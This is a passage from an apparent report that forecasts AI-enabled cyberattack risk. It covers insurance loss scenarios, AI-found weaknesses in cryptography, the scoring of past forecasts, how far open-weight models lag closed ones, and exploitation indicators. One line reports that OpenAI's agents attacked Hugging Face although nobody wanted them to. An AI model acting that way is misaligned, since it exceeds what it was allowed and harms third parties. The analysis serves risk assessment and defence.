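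Lloyd's had published much smaller figures six years earlier in *Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (2017). It describes one scenario in which hackers take down a cloud provider and another in which they attack widely used operating systems.

| Event or scenario | Loss | Multiple of NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya (actual) | About $10 billion | 1 |
| Attacks on common operating systems (2017 scenario) | $28.7 billion | 3 |
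| Cloud provider (2017 scenario) | $53 billion | 5 |
| Payments system (2023 scenario) | $3.5 trillion | 350 |

Much of the jump probably comes from the choice of target and from counting five years of lost output across the world. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so $3.5 trillion is less than 0.7% of five years' output. That loss is still far more than insurers could pay. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) puts all cyber insurance premiums for 2022 at about $9.2 billion, so the loss equals about 380 years of premiums at that level.

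The probability is the least reliable number in the Lloyd's scenario. According to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, the researchers put it at about 3.3% a year, or once in 30 years. Dividing the $3.5 trillion loss by 30 gives an expected loss of about $117 billion a year, more than eleven times the damage from NotPetya. If the true frequency is once in 300 years, the expected loss is about $12 billion a year.

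The historical record is too short to show which estimate is right. The chance of seeing no such attack in thirty years is 36% if the annual chance is one in 30, and 90% if it is one in 300. But NotPetya gives some reason to think that Lloyd's estimate is too high. If NotPetya was the only $10 billion attack of the past thirty years, Lloyd's estimate implies that a loss 350 times as large is just as common.

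### The Bank of Spain and the IMF

Lloyd's published its scenario when AI models could do little hacking. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, financial authorities described how AI might cause a similar event. Spain's central bank outlines an adverse scenario in which attackers exploit flaws faster and on a larger scale (Banco de España, 2026). Waves of attacks then hit many organisations at once, because banks and other businesses use the same operating systems and depend on a few suppliers. A flaw in a critical part of a payment system could stop some transactions for a while.

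Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026) quotes the IMF as warning in May that extreme losses from cyberattacks could "trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets". For example, a bank that can't process payments after an attack may have trouble borrowing because lenders can't tell how badly the attack has damaged it. If it has to sell assets quickly to raise cash, prices fall and other banks lose money too.

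To estimate the risk that a cyberattack on banks spreads to markets, a forecaster would need a probability for each step. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that attackers exploit a serious flaw in a payment system that many banks share, a 20% chance that the resulting outage lasts more than a few days, and a 20% chance that a long outage spreads to markets. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4% a year, or about once in 250 years. If AI tripled the first probability, the sequence would happen about once in 83 years. Defenders could offset that increase by making long outages a third as likely.

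IMF staff recommend something similar. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry less about new types of attack than about shared infrastructure and attacks too fast for people to respond to. They want institutions to limit how far a breach can spread and to practise recovering from one. They also doubt that companies will spend enough on this by themselves. A payments firm, for example, doesn't bear the losses of shops that can't take cards during an outage.

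### Weaknesses in cryptography

The scenarios so far all begin with a break-in. Defeating cryptography could also cause systemic harm, because an attacker might then read private messages or impersonate a bank without entering either side's computers. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and check each other's identity, and it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A fast solution to one of these problems would affect every system that relies on it, however carefully the software was written.

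In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. In September, Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argued that mathematics done by AI might break public-key encryption.

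On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, wrote that the attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

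A separate, more worrying set of findings concerned cryptography. On 2 December the NSA, the US code-breaking agency, said in a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weakened some cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of the cryptography itself and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret.

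They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders had to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the clues. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said the government's warning was serious and advised people to assume that both main types of public-key encryption on the web are affected. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that P-256, a common standard, was "broken", but he noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

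Cryptographers call a system broken if an attack needs noticeably less work than its designers intended. The best known attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a machine doing a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years, but if it took 2⁸⁰, the machine would need two weeks. The public doesn't know which of these cases the new findings are closer to, so outsiders can't estimate the expected loss.

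The remedy is to replace the affected cryptography before anyone can exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The US government had already moved its deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Soghoian warns that a rushed change could take down important systems. Even a successful change won't protect messages that someone has already recorded and can decrypt later.

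The time available depends on who else can make the same discoveries. In hacking, open-weight models have been four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is similar in mathematics, others could reach this level in 2027, well before the government's deadline.

Goldwasser wants companies to be careful about what they disclose, but opposes slowing the research because adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that the NSA had told the companies to stop this research, but Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency disputed claims that it had asked for a pause.

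### Thirty-five years of "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Sceptics can point to similar warnings in the past. The security writer Winn Schwartau told the US Congress in 1991 that the country risked an "electronic Pearl Harbor", and Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012. No cyberattack has yet done damage on that scale. The Record reports that British government research found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

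This record is only moderately strong evidence. Someone who started out undecided between Lloyd's one-in-30 annual chance and a one-in-300 annual chance should, after thirty years without a catastrophic attack, put about 71% on the lower figure and 29% on the higher one. Hardly any of those years are evidence about attackers who can use capable AI agents.

A second argument is that computer systems recover quickly, because an attack usually leaves buildings and machines intact. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights, but most of them were working again within about a week. However, CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours and helped its customers repair the damage, whereas an attacker could destroy backups first and strike again during the repairs.

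Motives also limit the danger. Criminals need victims who can pay, and most governments capable of crippling the world's payment systems depend on those systems themselves. But attacks can cause harm that nobody intended. NotPetya's makers aimed the worm at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though nobody wanted them to.

Rare motives matter more as hacking tools get cheaper. If one capable attacker in 10,000 wants mass destruction, a world with 1,000 capable attackers probably has none who want it, while a world with 100,000 has about ten. The argument that capable attackers lack the motive therefore weakens as hacking ability spreads, but the argument that victims can recover could grow stronger, since defenders can use AI to repair the damage, much as Hugging Face used it to investigate its break-in.

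## Forecasts made from 2016 to 2025 and how they turned out

It may take decades to find out whether the models of catastrophe are right, but the deadlines for some narrower forecasts have already passed. To avoid picking examples that make forecasters look wise or foolish, this section considers only forecasts about AI and hacking that people outside government made before 2026, and that gave a number, a deadline and an outcome others can look up. Few forecasts qualify, and most of those are about one test, Cybench.

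The rule excludes most predictions from the years after DARPA's 2016 all-machine contest, because they didn't include probabilities. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 researchers, covered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. It predicted that AI would let more people carry out attacks, more often and against more targets. By the autumn of 2026 all of this was happening. But in late 2023 the best models failed more than 90% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, and there was little public sign of such attacks. The report was right about the direction and its timing was probably too early, but it gave no numbers that would allow a firm verdict.

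### Three forecasts of one score

*Cybench* (2024) is a set of 40 CTF challenges from four professional contests. The fastest human team on each challenge took between two minutes and 25 hours to solve it. A model's score is the share of challenges it solves. Scores here also depend on the scaffold. In the original tests, the same change of scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and lowered GPT-4o's.

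Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted the score statistically in February 2025. They started from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer and which turns the votes into ratings. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, then an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a Cybench score:

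rating = a × release date + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × rating + d))

Ratings therefore rise steadily, while scores rise fastest around 50% and slow down near 100%. The team tested the method on six older benchmarks by withholding the later results. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. But some of these tests involved predicting only two months ahead, so they were weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for the following year would be.

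The method forecast a score of 55% for January 2026, assuming the team's own simple scaffold with at most 50 messages and two million tokens per attempt. A second forecast, which also used the best published results, was 66%, and this is the one to compare with record scores. The record at the end of 2025 was 82%, set by Claude Opus 4.5, which had solved 32 of 39 challenges. The forecast curve does not reach 82% until around July 2026, more than seven months after Opus 4.5 came out.

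AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The 421 respondents' median forecast for the best Cybench score of 2025 was 62%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 130 of them also gave a usable range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Only 70% of those ranges contained it, so these respondents were somewhat overconfident.

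*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, came closest, predicting 80% for December 2025 and 100% for December 2026. These figures were for the best model inside any company, with up to ten tries per challenge and at no more than the cost of human labour. A model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A public model that scored 82% on single attempts therefore probably beat Dean's 80% forecast by more than two points.

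| Forecast | Made | Best score predicted | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, end of 2025 | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | February 2025 | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| Dean, December 2025 (ten tries) | April 2025 | 80% | 82% (one try) | At least 2 points too low |

The result itself is uncertain. In April 2026 Anthropic published new scores after finding that it had marked some correct answers as wrong. Opus 4.5's score rose to 89%, which would add seven points to every miss in the table. But Anthropic had also cut the test from 39 challenges to 35 for technical reasons, and that change alone could account for the rise. If Opus 4.5 had failed all four dropped challenges, its original 32 successes would have given it 91% without any regrading.

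The same problem affects the forecast of when a model would reach 90%. Pimpale and colleagues' best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 100% on the 35 challenges, ten months before the best guess and two months before the interval began. But if it had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full test. Anthropic now considers Cybench too easy to be informative, so there is little reason to run the missing challenges.

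### Why the Cybench forecasts were low

The survey's forecast was too low partly because respondents were given an outdated score. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that the organisers told them the best score so far was 35%. The organisers had overlooked a US government test in which OpenAI's o1 scored 45%. The forecast of 62% implied that the odds of success would roughly triple from their level at 35%. Tripling the odds from 45% instead gives 71%, so the outdated score could explain about nine of the 20 points by which the forecast fell short.

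Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents had written and found two other mistakes. Some said the challenges were hard but did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but Anthropic published its scores.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress could be faster than they predicted, because they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before reasoning models. Better scaffolds raised their forecast by only 11 points on Cybench, compared with 33 on a test of software engineering, so they suspected that few people had yet tried hard to get good results on Cybench. If so, the results published by early 2025 understated what models could already do.

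The three misses all concern the same number, which one model from one company determined, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence that forecasters underestimate AI hacking ability.

### Scoring the yes-or-no questions

The Brier score measures how far a forecast on a yes-or-no question was from the outcome. If the event happens, an 80% forecast scores 0.04 and a 20% forecast scores 0.64.

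The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would rate one of its models "Medium" or higher for cybersecurity by the end of 2025, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. The median answer was 60%. OpenAI rated its research agent, Deep Research, Medium before changing the scale in April 2025, so the median scores 0.16, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. OpenAI later rated models High and then Critical in 2026. The survey didn't ask about those levels, so we can't tell whether its respondents would have predicted those ratings.

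Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have tried to predict harm as well as ability. For one question (Metaculus, 2023), 132 forecasters estimated the chance that language models would play an important part in a major cyberattack before 2025. For another (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), 84 forecasters estimated the chance that a G20 country would by then suffer an infrastructure disaster that cost over $1 billion and that people widely blamed on an AI cyberattack. Both questions resolved "No", so the final probabilities of 0.4% and 0.5% give almost perfect Brier scores of about 0.00002.

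Those scores are weak evidence of foresight because they use probabilities from the end of the period, when a disaster was easy to rate as unlikely because it had only a day left to happen. Someone who said 20% when the first question opened in September 2023 would have scored 0.04, which is still good but much worse than 0.00002. A useful comparison would need the probabilities from the first weeks.

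The score for a third forecast depends on what counts as "large-scale". A Metaculus question from January 2025 was whether generative AI would be an important cause of a large-scale cyberattack by the end of that year. The forecast, from just three people, was 19%. That year, Anthropic caught both spies and an extortionist using Claude against many organisations. If either case counts as large-scale, the forecast gets a poor score of 0.66. But a judge could decide that neither does, perhaps because only a few of the spies' intrusions succeeded, and the score would then be 0.04.

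### AI 2027's other hacking predictions

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how AI might become far more capable than people. In its account of late 2025, a fictional model called Agent-1 is good at hacking because of its training in coding and web browsing. A year after the scenario appeared, Anthropic gave much the same explanation for Mythos Preview's abilities.

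Dean's supplement also predicts a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a top team of five professionals would need.

| Date | Hacking horizon of the leading US company's AI | Implied doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | – |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
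| April 2027 | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 1 month |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 2 weeks |

No tester has measured this horizon, because AISI and Lyptus compare models with individual experts instead of elite teams. The growth rates for 2025 and 2026 are close to the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, although the newest models then did better than AISI's trend. The figures for 2027, however, are based on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research so much that hacking ability grows 500-fold in four months. The success of the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 is little evidence for that.

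In the scenario, the developer of a model called Agent-2 decides not to release it. In February 2027, Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once and exploit them faster than defenders can respond. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent scorecard of 53 of the scenario's predictions, counts the Agent-2 prediction as having come true about a year early, with Mythos Preview.

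The scenario resembles what happened in that Anthropic also withheld a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. But the scorecard treats the thousands of zero-days that Mythos Preview found as the predicted event, and the passage about Agent-2 doesn't give a number of flaws. It compares Agent-2 with the best human hackers, a comparison that can't be made from Anthropic's count of flaws. Attackers also did not overwhelm defenders in April 2026. A more cautious reading is that the scenario predicted the ability to find and exploit flaws up to ten months too late, and that its claim about defenders remains open.

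The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, later graded its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall, measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. The group thought AI was already a strong assistant to human hackers but was unsure how well it could hack on its own. It made this assessment in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A grade given in May would have been noticeably higher for hacking.

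### Too slow on ability, too fast on harm?

These results suggest a pattern in which forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon it will cause harm. The evidence for the first half is mixed, even within the AI Digest survey:

| Test | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
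| RE-Bench (AI research, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |

Respondents were close on two tests, too low on two and too high on one, which measured software skill. That overestimate matters because software skill is closely related to hacking skill. Pimpale and colleagues also overestimated software and underestimated hacking. Their forecast of 87% for SWE-bench Verified was six points too high. A general tendency to expect slow progress can't explain this combination of errors.

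Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, so her overestimates would include Cybench. She underestimated the AI companies' revenue.

Who makes the forecast also matters. Most of AI Digest's respondents came through its newsletter and social media, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Other groups underestimated AI progress by much more. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) gave probabilities for AI progress on four benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given the results that occurred an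 average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%, which score 0.95 and 0.84. None of these questions concerned hacking, but they show that a good record on other subjects didn't help much with AI.

Numerical forecasts support the second half of the pattern even less. On both Metaculus questions about harm before 2025, the crowd ended up correctly expecting nothing to happen. The warnings that came too early were mostly verbal, such as the 2018 report and the repeated predictions of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Forecasters who had to give a probability may have been more careful.

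Forecasters also sometimes underestimate how quickly people will use AI. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Criminals were slow to automate their attacks, but a general rule that use lags behind ability would have been wrong about ordinary customers, who took up AI much faster than expected.

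Financial losses from cyber-enabled crime also rose, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year, according to FBI figures cited in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). These figures include online fraud as well as hacking, and don't show how much of the increase AI caused. A 2022 prediction that AI would do little damage could therefore still be right, though any prediction that cybercrime losses would level off was wrong.

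The institute's panel of experts has since made forecasts that will be easier to score. In May and June 2026 its median expert predicted that losses reported to the FBI for 2026 would be $25 billion if AI progressed slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. If losses grew by 27% again, they would reach about $27 billion. The slow-progress forecast is below that trend, so a result of $27 billion would not by itself show that AI had increased losses.

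### Hindsight and selective memory

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, predicted that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism. The prediction was less clear than it looks now that Anthropic has withheld Mythos Preview, because "scare people" could refer to the public's reaction or to developers' risk ratings. Alexander was probably right by the public's reaction but wrong by OpenAI's ratings, since OpenAI rated models High for biological risk in 2025, before it gave any model that rating for cybersecurity.

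Vague claims can also seem more impressive with time. In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argued that AI can turn rare hacking expertise into something that average criminals can buy or download. Artex, which appeared less than a year later, fits this description well, but the essay gave no date for the change, so it would have looked just as prescient if Artex had appeared in 2030.

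Bold predictions also have the advantage that people repeat the successful ones. Suppose 50 commentators each make a different bold prediction with a 10% chance of coming true. About five will be right, and interviewers will ask them how they knew. The other 45 will rarely mention theirs. Someone looking back later will find five apparent experts, although none of the 50 had any special skill.

The remedy is to publish a list of forecasts in advance and grade all of them. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has done this with 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, most of them about subjects other than hacking. By its own grading, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if partly right forecasts count as half. These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how difficult the forecasts were, since a forecaster can easily reach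 90% by predicting the obvious. Attaching a probability to each forecast would solve that problem, because the Brier score gives little credit for calling a nearly certain event 60% likely and heavily penalizes calling an unlikely event certain.

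## What the cases share, where they differ, and which indicators give early warning

Nobody can grade a forecast until its deadline passes, so someone preparing for next year also needs figures that change before attacks and losses do. Some of the data series in the earlier cases provide such figures, but they differ in what they measure and who publishes them.

### Tests without defenders, attacks without a count of failures

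| Case | Quantity | How long it stood | Who had an interest | Defenders present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 4.7-month doubling time | Ability in tests | About two months | A public body that studies AI risk | No |
| ExploitBench | Ability in tests | Under four months | AI companies that publish their scores | No |
| Zero Energy | Ability in tests | Fell in AISI's first published results | The same public body | Security software, but no people |
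| XBOW on HackerOne | Ability against real systems | About a year | A start-up selling the system | Owners had invited the testing |
| Hugging Face break-in | Ability against real systems | Still stands | Both companies, which could face blame | Yes |
| Artex attacks | Attackers' use | Still spreading in late 2026 | Security firms that sell protection | Yes, of varying quality |
| NCSC's view that attackers mostly do familiar things faster | Attackers' use | Since January 2024 | An agency that people blame more for missed attacks than for false alarms | Not applicable |
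| Lloyd's payment-system scenario | Damage | Untested | An insurance market | Assumed |

The results about tests became outdated fastest, partly because they were precise. A doubling time of 4.7 months can turn out wrong within weeks, while a claim as vague as "familiar things faster" would be consistent with almost any outcome.

Nearly everyone who published a result had some stake in it, though these stakes didn't all favor the same conclusion. An AI company can use a high hacking score to advertise a model and then reassure the public that attackers gained little from it. VulnCheck, which considers AI-assisted discovery overhyped, sells its own vulnerability data. AISI and CAISI have no product to sell, so their tests are the best basis for comparing models.

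The most important difference for forecasting is whether anyone was defending against the attack. In the tests, we know how many attempts failed, but no security team was trying to stop them. Real attacks do meet defenders, but the public hears mostly about the ones that succeed, so nobody can say what share of AI attacks on well-defended networks work.

### How far open-weight models trail the closed ones

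Developers can't monitor or withdraw a model once anyone can download its weights, so AISI treats open-weight models' lag behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare.

To measure the lag, testers look for the closed model that performed about as well as the new open-weight one and compare release dates. CAISI (2026) does this with a method from school testing, which estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task:

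chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its spring tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success, so on a task it solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

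| Tester | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus | Best models in its 2026 study | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 8 months, across five subjects |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months on short hacking tasks, over 7 on a simulated network |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months on hacking, about 6 overall |
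| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short hacking tasks, almost 7 on a simulated network |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | About 5 months on simulated networks |

The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder, and CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 comes from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, gave a similar range of five to seven months in June.

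AISI's "4 to 7 months" combines two estimates for GLM-5.2, four months on short tasks and seven on a simulated network, so the range is not a margin of error. AISI trusts the seven-month figure less because it has few networks to test on. AISI also found that the gap has narrowed since 2025, by comparing a couple of models with earlier tests it ran internally.

A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. If time horizons double every eight months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leading models can. If they double every 4.7 months, a model five and a half months behind can handle tasks only 44% as long. Some of the reduction in lag may therefore reflect faster progress by the leading models.

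The choice of test matters even more. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with closed models released two months earlier, while CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so its figure is more credible.

The lag also differs between skills. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test that involves known vulnerabilities, so it had no lag there. It was still behind at writing exploits, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

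### Projecting when an ability becomes freely available

Suppose a company releases a closed model in January 2027 that can take over a network while a security team tries to stop it. With a lag of four to seven months, a model that anyone can download could do the same between May and August 2027. Attackers could plug it into Artex, so they would need little time to build tools for it. If public evidence of the attacks takes another two or three months to appear, as it did with the rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026, it would appear between July and November 2027.

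The same calculation, starting from Claude Mythos Preview's announcement in April 2026, gives August to November. GLM-5.3 arrived in mid-August with an ExploitBench score close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours, fewer than the 157 that Mythos Preview had completed in two hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos Preview's successor on AISI's simulated networks, followed in early November. The projection was therefore roughly right, but the date depends on which ability is compared.

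Several things could make the 2027 projection wrong:

- The lag runs from a closed model's release. If the company demonstrates the ability in January but releases the model in March, the open-weight version may not arrive until July to October.
- The next lag may fall outside the range. With AISI's 2025 figures of six to ten months, the window would be July to November.
- Developers may hold back. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work, and Axios reported that the US government seemed to be considering rules for open models. A Chinese developer might not be bound by them.
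- Someone could steal the closed model's weights, which would cut the lag to nothing.

A forecaster could reasonably put a little over 50% probability on the May-to-August window and most of the remainder on later dates, because an ability that depends on long, careful work has so far spread more slowly than skill on short tasks.

### From disclosure to exploitation

The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack tells defenders how fast they have to patch. Google's figures, which xm4ch1ne (2026), in *The find-fix asymmetry*, has collected, show a steep fall in the average time from a fix to the first attack:

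| Year | Average days from fix to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

A negative number means that exploitation came before the fix. *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, says the latest figure shows that exploitation before a fix is now routine (Kutscher, 2026). But the figure is a mean, so a few long-running zero-days can pull it down. If attackers exploit eight flaws five days after the fix and two flaws 55 days before it, the mean is −7 days, although 80% of the flaws were exploited after the fix.

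AI can't explain most of this fall. The average had already dropped to five days by 2023, when even the best models could do little hacking. Kutscher also doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

More recent figures mostly point to faster exploitation, but the numbers differ enormously:

- The security company Rapid7 found that in 2025 the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*.
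- For the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).
- VulnCheck's median from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026 (Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

VulnCheck's figure is probably so much longer because it counts every flaw that newly shows signs of exploitation, including flaws published years ago. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. So attackers seem to have become faster at exploiting published flaws, while zero-days made up a slightly smaller share of the total.

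Even the drop in the median may not mean that attackers work faster. Suppose that of every 10,000 flaws published in a month, attackers exploit 20 straight away and 20 a year later. If the number published stays the same every month, half of newly exploited flaws are recent. If publication then doubles, attackers exploit 40 recent flaws and still only 20 old ones, so two-thirds are recent and the median delay falls. Publication did grow by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. A better measure is the number of flaws published in a given period that attackers exploit within a month of publication. Garrity counted roughly 200 for the first half of 2026, about the same as for earlier periods.

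### Counting exploited flaws

CISA keeps the best-known count, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, and adds a flaw once it has evidence that someone has used it in an attack. It added 187 flaws in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts the additions up to 27 November of each year:

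| Period | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 152 | 172 | +13% |
| August to 27 November | 72 | 152 | +111% |
| Total | 224 | 324 | +45% |

The jump since August is too large to be noise. CISA never added more than 31 flaws in a month during the first seven months of 2026, but it added 43 in September and 42 in most of November. Comparing these figures with 2025 somewhat exaggerates the jump because that autumn was quiet, but the monthly pace still rose by almost 60% from the first seven months of 2026.

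The number of published flaws has grown even more. More than 100,000 had appeared in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Microsoft alone issued 1,415 advisories in October, compared with about 100 a month before June (Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*). Attackers had already exploited one of the 1,415 when Microsoft published them. According to Talos, Cisco's security research unit, exploitation has grown more slowly than publication because attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they use the same ones repeatedly (Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

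For that reason, the catalogue is a poor measure of how much hacking occurs. A flaw adds one entry whether criminals use it against ten firms or ten thousand, and break-ins with stolen passwords add none. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November involved no new weaknesses, whereas 71% of the catalogue's 2026 additions were flaws with a 2026 identifier. The increases in attacks and in catalogue additions happened at about the same time but may have different causes. The number of new entries linked to ransomware did not rise, with 28 in 2026 and 29 in the same part of 2025.

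The total also depends on the source. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239. KBY's monthly figures for CISA's list add up to 146, but Flashpoint puts that list at 82, perhaps because Flashpoint leaves out older flaws. A third of the flaws VulnCheck counted were in website publishing systems, where specialist firms have become much more active in reporting flaws. Forecasters should therefore name one list and use it throughout.

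### The indicators in causal order

A new ability usually appears in private tests, then in public models, open-weight models and ready-made tools, and finally in attacks and losses.

| Indicator | What it leads, and by how long | Who publishes it | Latest value | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test results | Public models, by days to months | AISI, CAISI, AI companies | Two models took over Zero Energy in every completed run | Results may come out after the model does |
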